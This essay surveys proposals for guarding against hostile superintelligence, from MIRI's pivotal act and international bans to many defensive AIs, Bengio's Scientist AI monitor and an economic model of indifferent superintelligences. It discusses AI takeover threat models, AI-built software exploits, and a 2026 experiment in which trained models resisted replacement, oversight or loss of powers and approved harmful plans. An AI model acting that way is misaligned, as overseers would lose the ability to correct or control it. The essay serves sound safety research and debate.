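A pivotal act is one large action by which an AI ends the danger of others building a hostile superintelligence. According to a chronology in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky began writing in June 2015 about an AI for this purpose, which he called a task-directed AGI. Unlike a Sysop, it would carry out a limited job for its operators and leave the future of humanity to them.

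| | Sysop | AI Nanny | Task-directed AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Indefinite | Up to 200 years, unless people renew it | As long as the task takes |
| What it must understand | What is good for everyone | Which technologies are dangerous and what most people would oppose | How to do one job without serious side effects |
| Who decides what comes next | The AI | A more intelligent AI, after long human research | The operators |

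Yudkowsky gave several examples of such tasks, which a commenter quotes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. The AI could upload people and run them at speeds closer to its own. It could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it could design nanotechnology that made one of these possible. In conversations at the institute, people also discussed an AI that would melt all GPUs, the chips used to train most AI systems. One participant suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that this was far too small.

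The narrower task makes the first condition, benevolence, easier for the AI to meet, because a machine that melts chips doesn't need to know what makes a human life go well. It must still be capable enough to outwit every government and company that wants to keep its chips, and safe enough to stop afterwards. But the narrower task also makes the operators' benevolence more important. Yudkowsky acknowledged an "ongoing moral hazard", because people with such a machine could keep giving it new orders. The builders of a Sysop would be tempted to misuse it mainly while choosing its goals.

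Wei Dai, the computer scientist who had argued for human enhancement instead, objected that melting the GPUs would not end the danger, because everyone would start building new ones the next day. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. Factories will make as many chips in the next year as exist today, so melting them all would set the stock back by only a year, and researchers would keep everything they had learned. The AI could also destroy the factories, or it could stay on watch and melt each new batch, but the second would make it a permanent guardian again.

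A short delay would be more useful if researchers could get more done during it. One commenter recalled that, from around 2016, the institute hoped to stabilise the world and then have a team, probably of uploads, solve the full problem of friendliness. If uploads thought a thousand times as fast as other people, they could do a thousand years of research in one year. The plan would then need both a successful pivotal act and working uploads. Wei Dai said that the task Yudkowsky really had in mind was not melting GPUs and remains secret, but he thought it probably had similar problems.

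### How the institute changed its mind

Yudkowsky's first plan left little room for caution. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, for a "seed AI" that could redesign itself until it was more intelligent than any human. He wanted it to arrive before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He defined the goal as at least one greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe", so the plan already included the idea of a guardian. He also proposed a Singularity Institute to fund the work. He told supporters to be ready to oppose AI regulation or evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

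Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, in July 2000. In a 2024 account of its history, MIRI says that its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to this account, Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. This simplifies the story a little, because in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) Yudkowsky already wanted programmers to design friendliness into the machine. He later changed his mind mainly about how hard that would be.

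The institute still meant to build the AI. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us." In October 2013 he discussed the plan with Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, and three sceptical outsiders, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky's summary that civilisation was not dealing with friendliness, "so our mission: just go do it."

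Yudkowsky added that the work did not have to happen at MIRI, but it had to happen in a project that took safety seriously from the beginning. He had never had much hope of approaching another project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He doubted that anyone could add friendliness to a finished system.

Testing would not be enough either, he argued, because of what he called context change. If you draw 1,000 balls from a barrel, you learn a lot about the next ball from that barrel. But when an AI that has behaved well in 10,000 simulations first acts in the real world, its actions are like balls from a different barrel. Becoming superintelligent would change its circumstances even more.

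In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Companies later took roughly that route. A team that rejected that approach as unsafe would need a slower method, which is why Shane Legg had warned in 2008 that the institute would probably not be the first to build AGI.

From 2017 MIRI looked for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align, and from 2018 it kept most of this research secret. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that the programme had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2026) says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe."

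Yudkowsky once told Bill Joy that there was no "we" who could give up a technology, but his institute, MIRI, is now trying to create one. In October 2026 it updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, meant to show that China is willing to engage on global AI governance.

### The argument of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers for a halt. Their warning applies even to developers who mean well. If present methods cannot give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, a group that tries to build a guardian will build a hostile superintelligence by mistake.

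MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that the institute wrote independently of the book in the same year, reaches the same conclusion in four steps:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating any professional in a match to never losing one.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long tasks require it to find ways round obstacles. The chess program Stockfish has no human desires, yet it adjusts to whatever its opponent does and keeps playing to win.
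3. Its goals will be the wrong ones. Developers do not write an AI's goals into it. They grow the AI through training, which rewards its behaviour and may leave it with different goals inside. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but gave them a taste for sugar that now leads them to junk food.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will be lethal. People will be in its way, and it will resist attempts to change its goals or switch it off.

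MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. That is very high confidence for an argument with four steps. If each step is 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 66 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the steps must average more than 97 per cent.

The third step is the most disputed. Evolution could not inspect its creations or plan ahead, whereas developers can test an AI, study its workings and train it again. MIRI replies that many important problems do not appear until an AI is powerful enough to resist correction, so developers must solve them on the first critical attempt. This is a modern version of Yudkowsky's argument about context change. If the argument is right, good behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence of how a guardian would behave.

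Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to supervise the world's most powerful AI chips. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that supervision, and they want countries to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks the rules.

### Wei Dai's case against the old plan

MIRI gave up its plan mainly because alignment proved so hard. In late 2025 Wei Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy.

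His first reason was that the institute relied on its own metaethics, its theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Philosophers disagree deeply about metaethics, but Yudkowsky thought he had solved it, and his team would have built its answer into a machine with power over everyone. Wei Dai had raised a similar doubt in 2013 in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, where he argued from the record of past attempts at philosophy that a small team was very unlikely to get so many different problems fully right. A team with a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of ten independent questions would have a 35 per cent chance of being right about all of them.

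He also thought a small, secretive team would miss what he calls illegible safety problems, meaning dangers that are hard to notice or explain to others. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system is secure, only to find a false assumption in them after the whole field had checked them for years. A team working quickly and in secret on a less well-understood problem could expect to do worse. If the team realised this, it would never dare to launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless.

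Two more reasons concern the fourth condition, that people could accept the guardian's power. Success would have given a small group the power to remake or destroy the world, at least for a time. Most people would not have trusted MIRI, or any similar group, with that power if they had known about the plan, so the group would have had to act against their wishes.

Finally, Wei Dai argued that the plan encouraged rivals and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to win support. Legg first heard about AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Legg then co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start that company.

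### What the plan's defenders say

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who had also doubted that more geniuses would help, answered the last point by distinguishing Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI from his warnings that superintelligence was important and dangerous. Byrnes thought the warnings might have sped up the race, but he doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, since they probably didn't expect it to build anything powerful. The stories about Legg and Altman fit this explanation. But Wei Dai had himself proposed publicising the dangers of AI in 2004, so the objection partly applies to his own alternative.

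Byrnes conceded the other four points but thought nobody could avoid them. A large international project would also have to rely on unsettled ethics, would overlook hidden dangers and would leave a few people with enormous power. It would probably go ahead against most people's wishes, because if it waited for consent, someone else would build the AI first. He summed up the case for the old plan as "This is a very bad plan, but every other possible plan is even worse." To refute that, a critic has to show that another plan would work better.

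Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who works on enhancing future children, thought nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right for a group with a truly aligned design to build it first. If the group had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly and had a decent process for deciding how to use it, he would want them to go ahead, even with something like burning all the GPUs. Wei Dai replied that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so too many groups would think the exception applied to them. He would want thousands of leading researchers to examine the design for years or decades, as cryptographers do with a new standard, and a secret race leaves no time for that.

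Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Wei Dai's claim that MIRI had planned to take over the world, and Wei Dai changed his post to say "world-altering". Habryka saw a huge difference between planning to seize such power and advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act. He also credited MIRI with stopping when its research failed, as Carl Shulman had predicted a good team would. MIRI's decision to stop is some evidence against Wei Dai's fear of recklessness, but stopping was easy because MIRI never had a machine that seemed ready to launch. Wei Dai thought everyone was lucky that MIRI's designs had fallen so far short, since one that almost worked might have destroyed the world.

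### Bans and limits in place of a guardian

Habryka calls an international ban a pivotal act too, one that people could carry out without an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, contains a draft agreement to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. According to MIRI's summary, it would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research.

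It needs both parts because training limits cap the number of calculations a developer may use, and better methods achieve more with the same number. Suppose a dangerous AI needs a hundred times as many calculations as the cap allows, and each year researchers need only a third as many as the year before for the same result. The cap would stop working after about four years. Byrnes is even less hopeful about controlling chips, because he thinks superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing power. He believes Yudkowsky himself hopes for a delay of at most a decade or two, after which people would still need another plan.

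The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence without specifying how to enforce it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These requirements are close to the first and fourth conditions for a guardian. The statement does not require a friendly superintelligence to arrive before a hostile one, because there is no race to win while a ban holds. However, no guardian would be ready if someone secretly broke the ban.

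## Many defensive AIs in place of one

Some AI developers have preferred many defensive AIs because someone could break a ban on superintelligence in secret, and a single guardian AI could go wrong with nobody left to correct it. If nearly everyone has a capable AI and most of these AIs behave well, they might together restrain a hostile one, so nobody would have to trust a single AI with the world. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that a friendly majority of AIs would protect people from an unfriendly minority, but he thought it more likely that the first superintelligence would determine the outcome.

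### OpenAI's founding argument

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has the more cautious wording "as is possible safely".

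In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether they would also be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. But he said nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

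Altman's plan still began with a race. In May 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment. If the first superintelligence can prevent all later ones, many AIs would exist only if OpenAI won and then chose to share its power.

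Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the argument more bluntly to TIME in January 2024: "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He wanted developers to publish their models so that progress would be as fast as possible and "the bad guys always trail behind". He said that if someone built a badly behaved AI, smarter, good AIs would take it down, as police and armies do with criminals and invaders. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which openly published AI would remove. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons, but he also called them a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

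Publishing a model does not by itself keep bad actors behind, because they can download it on the same day as everyone else. Defenders would need some other advantage, such as more computers or better organisation. LeCun also favoured openness for a separate reason. He worried that a few companies might otherwise control everyone's "information diet", as he put it in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. This concern about who holds power would remain even if no AI ever turned hostile.

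LeCun had also suggested, in a 2016 post that he marked as not really serious, building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy a hostile general one. He reasoned that with equal computing power the specialist would win, because its opponent would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, did not address this suggestion but objected that the people LeCun was criticising did not expect a dangerous AI to be malevolent. LeCun also overlooked that the specialist could hardly be narrow if it had to anticipate every kind of attack that a general intelligence could think of.

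### Alexander's Model T bomb

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, responded to OpenAI within a week with an imaginary history. In 1920, a group of people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a version that anyone can build from Model T parts and send instructions to every household, but a mistake in building it destroys the hemisphere. Within a week, the bombs destroy both hemispheres, before any country can gain a monopoly.

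Alexander thought Altman and Musk had assumed that somebody could control a superintelligence. He wrote that if Dr Evil could, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", since someone would have solved the hardest part of the problem. He was more afraid of Dr Amoral, who means no harm but skips the safety work. If Dr Good discovers how to build a superintelligence and publishes the research, but waits to finish testing before switching one on, Dr Amoral can download the plans and switch one on first. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer determine how soon one is switched on. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* adds that a credible new competitor also puts pressure on the existing ones.

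Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. There would then be many roughly equal AIs, and the main question would be who owned them. But if an AI went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond ours in a month, people would have no time to distribute equal AIs that could police each other. He argued that evolution had already produced one such jump. It took about 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Most of the second step came from accumulating knowledge rather than better brains, so it is weak evidence about how quickly an AI's intelligence would rise.

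Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of this in a January 2016 email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that everyone should benefit from the results but the company need not share the science. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its strongest models private. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

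Under this policy, "many AIs" means many copies of a few models. Millions of people may each have an assistant, but assistants copied from the same model share its faults.

Bill Hibbard, who had debated Yudkowsky over Friendly AI, defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the scale of computing needed for the first human-level AI mattered, and he wanted the public to overwhelmingly oppose secret, large-scale projects. The need for hardware would stop Dr Amoral from running the plans at home, but it would not stop a careless company with a data centre.

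So far Hibbard has been right about hardware, and AI has improved gradually enough for several developers to stay within months of each other. That is closer to the world in which Alexander thought OpenAI's plan could work. His other requirement, that people can easily control AI, has still not been met, and open models do not reliably refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks that evaluators gave it.

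### The offence-defence balance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, advised OpenAI when it began. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he rejected the argument that, because good people outnumber bad ones, good AIs will defeat bad AIs. A well-meaning owner may still have an AI that pursues harmful goals. Even if most AIs are good, they may lose if attack is much easier than defence.

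The offence-defence balance can be written as a ratio, *b*, the amount that defenders must spend to cancel one unit of spending on attack. If well-behaved AIs have a share *g* of all resources and hostile ones have the rest, the defenders hold out when

*g*/(1 − *g*) ≥ *b*.

Suppose defence takes *b* times the resources of the attack it counters. Defensive AIs with 99 per cent of all resources can then hold out as long as *b* is no more than 99, and with 90 per cent, as long as it is no more than 9. A bare majority is enough only if defence takes no more resources than attack. Altman's comparison with human society depends on *b* being fairly low, as it is for burglary, where one criminal can't ruin everyone at once.

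The ratio depends on the kind of attack, which the attacker chooses. Bengio's main example was biological weapons. A hostile AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders still had to find a cure. People rarely use such weapons in war because the disease may spread to their own side or mutate until their cure stops working. These risks would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

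The speed of factories and human bodies also limits defense against a pathogen. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a single case would grow to more cases than there are people in about 100 days. Real epidemics slow down as people recover, die or stay at home. Still, 100 days is roughly how long international health planners hope it will take to develop a vaccine against a new disease, and making billions of doses would take longer. A good AI might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but people might then need months to make and deliver it. Masks and air filters also work against unknown pathogens, but people must have them before the attack.

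Computer networks are easier to defend in some ways. Developers can search their own code for flaws before an attacker sees it, and they can copy a repair to millions of machines with little effort, removing the flaw from each one. But attackers can copy their work just as easily and use one flaw against every machine that still has it. Which side has the advantage depends heavily on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the repair reaches users.

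### AI in computer security

Computer security comes closest to a real test of the many-defenders argument, because capable AIs already both attack and defend computer systems. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested automated defence in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. Together, they found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted (77 per cent) and repaired 43 (61 per cent). In the semi-final a year earlier, entrants had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. In the final, the average repair took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

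These results are impressive for a defence at that price, but an attacker would need only one of the 16 flaws that all seven systems missed.

In 2026 American AI companies went further and gave defenders early access to their strongest models. *a year to fix security*, by jyn, describes two such programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, which helped companies, foundations and governments find and repair flaws before openly available models could find them. Z.ai took a similar but much shorter precaution in August, when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

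Mozilla's work on its Firefox web browser shows how much a strong model can help defenders. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported that 14 were severe, almost a fifth of the number of severe flaws Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. After receiving a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla concluded in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Until then, it had hoped only to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. Its optimism is reasonable if AI removes old flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

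### How long a lead protects

Attackers eventually get models comparable to the defenders'. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show a trend, but both estimates give defenders only a few months.

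Finding flaws during those months is not enough, because users also have to install the repairs. For illustration, let developers take two months to find and repair a flaw. After that, half of the machines that still lack the repair install it in each interval of *h* months. If the lead is *L* months, the share of machines still vulnerable when it runs out is

2^(−(*L* − 2)/*h*).

| Half the remaining machines update every | Still vulnerable after a lead of 6.5 months | Still vulnerable after a lead of 4 months |
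|---|---|---|
| Week | Under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Month | 4% | 25% |
| Six months | 59% | 79% |

Browsers usually update themselves, so most users would be safe in time. Hospital equipment and factory controllers may go years without an update, so even the longer lead would do little to protect them.

The repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them on its own. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight attacks that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

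A weaker model can also turn published repairs into working attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this with Firefox repairs for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The repairs were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the best models at finding and exploiting flaws, but defenders had already found these ones. Once a repair is public, the six-month lead no longer protects users, and their safety depends on how soon they install the repair.

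Keeping the details of bugs secret helps defenders a little. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read the changed code. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities away from attackers.

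Hurried repairs can break things, so the obvious response of installing repairs faster carries a risk. If one repair in a thousand causes a serious failure, an organisation that installs 30 repairs in a month has a 3 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and one that installs 423 has a 35 per cent chance.

In November 2026 a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, wrote that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no sign that attackers had caused the failures or that they were connected. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also described a race to repair flaws that AI tools had uncovered, which can itself cause failures,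 but this does not mean AI caused the November outages. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, stressed that these systems failed without any attack.

Computer security is a favourable test for the defenders, who got the strongest models first because the developers chose who could use them. A hostile superintelligence might itself be the strongest AI, which would give the attacker the lead. It could also attack with a pathogen instead of through computer networks. And people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack and learn from it, which they could not do after extinction.

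The test also provides little evidence about an AI's loyalty. Mozilla could check the flaws its AI reported, but it could not easily tell whether a much more intelligent AI had deliberately left one out.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's answer to the problem of loyalty is a checker with no goals, which he and his colleagues proposed in February 2025 under the name Scientist AI. An AI agent chooses actions to achieve goals, whereas Scientist AI would only explain what it observes and answer questions. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presented building this non-agentic AI as the first step towards safe agents.

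Like MIRI, he thinks current training methods give AIs goals that nobody intended. For example, models that learn to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. An AI with such goals would make a poor guard because it might cooperate with the agent it was supposed to watch.

One part of Scientist AI would propose theories that could explain the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over these theories, giving more weight to those the evidence supports. When an agent proposed an action, its developers could ask Scientist AI how likely the action was to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was above some limit. An example with invented numbers shows why Scientist AI should consider more than one theory.

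| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Best supported | 90% | 0.01% |
| Less likely | 9% | 1% |
| Unlikely | 1% | 50% |

Under the best-supported theory, the risk is 0.01 per cent. The weighted average is about 0.6 per cent, 60 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the two theories that are probably wrong. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, a checker that used only the best-supported theory would allow the action, but Scientist AI would block it.

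The low limit would also stop many harmless actions, so competitors would be tempted to raise it or stop using the checker. The checker would have to understand the world well enough to predict the effects of a superintelligent agent's plan. People could also turn the checker into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer.

Even a perfect Scientist AI would restrain only the agents whose owners used it. It could make a society's defensive AIs more trustworthy, which would help meet the condition of benevolence, but they would still have to stop everyone else's agents. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million, far less than a leading company spends on training a model, and in 2026 he was still appealing for more researchers and computing power.

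### Rivalry among hostile superintelligences

Altman, LeCun and Bengio all wanted at least some AIs to be on humanity's side. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers what would happen if none were. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. It will trade for the zinc rather than steal it if a government can punish theft and punishing theft costs less than tolerating it.

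Thompson then supposes that the machine is too powerful for any government to punish but has equally powerful rivals that it cannot rob. People can move their zinc production from one machine's territory to another's. In each period, the local machine can either steal everything or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it steals everything, they leave for good and its income falls.

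Let *S* be what it gains from stealing everything once, *T* what it gains in each period from skimming, and *s* what it gains in each period after people have left. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be its patience, meaning how much it values income in the next period compared with the same income now. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The machine therefore skims when

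*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the future income it loses by driving people away, and the right side is what it gains today by taking everything. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, it skims when *δ* is at least 0.67. If leaving is hard and it still collects 35 per period after stealing (*s* is 35), *δ* must be at least 0.92. Competition therefore protects people better when they can leave more easily.

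People also need a better machine to go to, and Thompson assumes that a rival would take less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The protection fails if the machines agree not to compete for people, or if one becomes much stronger than the rest. He also assumes that no machine can rob its rivals, which means that superintelligences can defend themselves well against each other. If attack were easier, one machine could conquer the others, and a war between them might kill the people they were competing for.

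Thompson argues that even a monopolist would have a reason for restraint. People who expect to lose everything stop producing, so a patient machine would tax them instead, as would a dictator who expects to stay in power. This requires the same inequality to hold, except that *s* is now what the machine can take from people who have stopped making an effort. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, might make them more likely to take everything at once.

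In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on until the machine pays them in advance. Buying zinc is worth *E* to the machine and ignoring people is worth *I*. If *β* is how much it values a payoff after a short delay compared with the same payoff now, the machine will pay people when *β* is at least *I*/*E*. For example, if ignoring them is worth 8 and buying is worth 10, it will pay when *β* is at least 0.8. Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

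If humanity survived under a machine that taxed people forever, that would still be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. Thompson says the same model also fits enslavement, where a "rational slave-owner" provides healthcare because healthy slaves produce more.

His optimism depends most on the assumption that a superintelligence would find people useful enough to keep. He argues that it would leave dull work such as making zinc to humans, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. But it could build simple machines for the dull work and use the land and energy that people now need, much as Moravec expected robots to price humans out of the market. Bengio similarly argues that deals last only when neither side is confident of defeating the other.

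If the superintelligence gets 40 in each period by taxing people, and machines on the same land would yield 50, replacing the people would gain it 10 per period. If replacement costs 200 once, it is profitable when 10/(1 − *δ*) is greater than 200, which is true for any *δ* above 0.95. In this version, a more patient superintelligence has a stronger reason to get rid of people.

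## Whether today's models could be trusted as guardians

Competition among indifferent superintelligences might keep people alive for a time, but a guardian has to care about people. Researchers can't yet test whether a superintelligence would, but they can test today's AI models, the most likely starting point for one. In 2026, researchers learned a good deal about how these models respond to bad orders and human supervision.

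### Training a virtuous model and a subordinate one

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on two opposite ideals of character from Aristotle. The virtuous agent, based on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is truthful and fair, refuses to degrade itself, and treats every instruction "as an object of judgment and evaluation, not as command". The subordinate agent, based on the account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics*, leaves the choice of goals to humans and finds its good in serving them.

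The training method, Constitutional AI, relies on a written list of principles called a constitution. It has three steps:

1. A model with little or no safety training answers a question, such as how to steal a wallet.
2. A model that has been given the constitution criticises the answer and rewrites it.
3. The researchers train the target model on the question together with the rewritten answer.

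A model given either constitution refuses to help with the theft, citing its integrity under the virtuous constitution and its purpose of serving humanity lawfully under the subordinate one. The answers differ more on questions about the model itself, such as whether it is happy for humans to monitor everything it does.

Del Pinal and colleagues then measured two kinds of danger, the first of which was misuse. They sent the models harmful requests and placed them in ten fictional companies where an expert had warned in writing that a plan was illegal or unsafe. Managers had overruled the expert, and the model's task was to issue the approval.

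The second was resistance to human control. One test recorded whether the models agreed with 779 statements on topics such as power and oversight. In longer conversations, another AI played someone who pressed the model to give up some authority or resource. In the last test, the model read company emails reporting a decision that affected it, such as replacing it or requiring human approval for its actions, and could respond in any way.

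These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, after training on 2,000 examples. The one-sentence version replaced the virtuous constitution with an instruction such as "Be virtuous." The control learned only from ordinary helpful answers, with no constitution.

| | Virtuous | One-sentence virtuous | Subordinate | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a harmful plan | 8.5% | 8.7% | 63.0% | 17.5% |
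| Complies with a harmful request | 9.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Gives the risky answer about itself | 49.7% | 47.4% | 29.1% | 49.8% |
| Acts against a decision that affects it | 51.2% | 43.7% | 29.3% | 54.3% |
| Holds on to its powers under pressure (1 to 10) | 5.95 | Not tested | 3.85 | 4.83 |

The subordinate model resisted least, but it approved most of the harmful plans, even though its constitution called for obedience only to "lawful and reasoned commands". Del Pinal and colleagues explain that a model trained to comply against its own judgement will also comply with wicked orders. The virtuous model rejected most of the harmful plans but was much more willing to oppose decisions about itself.

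### How much the experiment shows

Whether training in virtue makes an AI more dangerous, as the paper's title suggests, depends on the comparison. A small model that already had ordinary safety training gave risky answers 32 per cent of the time. Training it on 1,000 examples of virtue raised that share to 53 per cent, while the same amount of obedience training lowered it to 15 per cent. Compared with the control, however, virtue training hardly changed how often Qwen acted against decisions, and it reduced the rate in a larger model, Mistral-Large, from 52 to 43 per cent. The virtue-trained Qwen resisted more than the control only in the longer conversations. The firmer finding is that obedience training reduces resistance much more than virtue training does.

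The scoring also makes the virtuous model look more alarming than it was. In the email scenarios, the model counted as acting against a decision even if it only objected, as a conscientious employee might. Wanting to be more creative also counted as a risky answer. The differences that matter most for a guardian are about oversight. The virtuous Qwen model gave the risky answer to 43 per cent of the statements about independence from human oversight, compared with 10 per cent for the subordinate one. For statements about acquiring power, the figures were 28 and 23 per cent, too close to tell the models apart.

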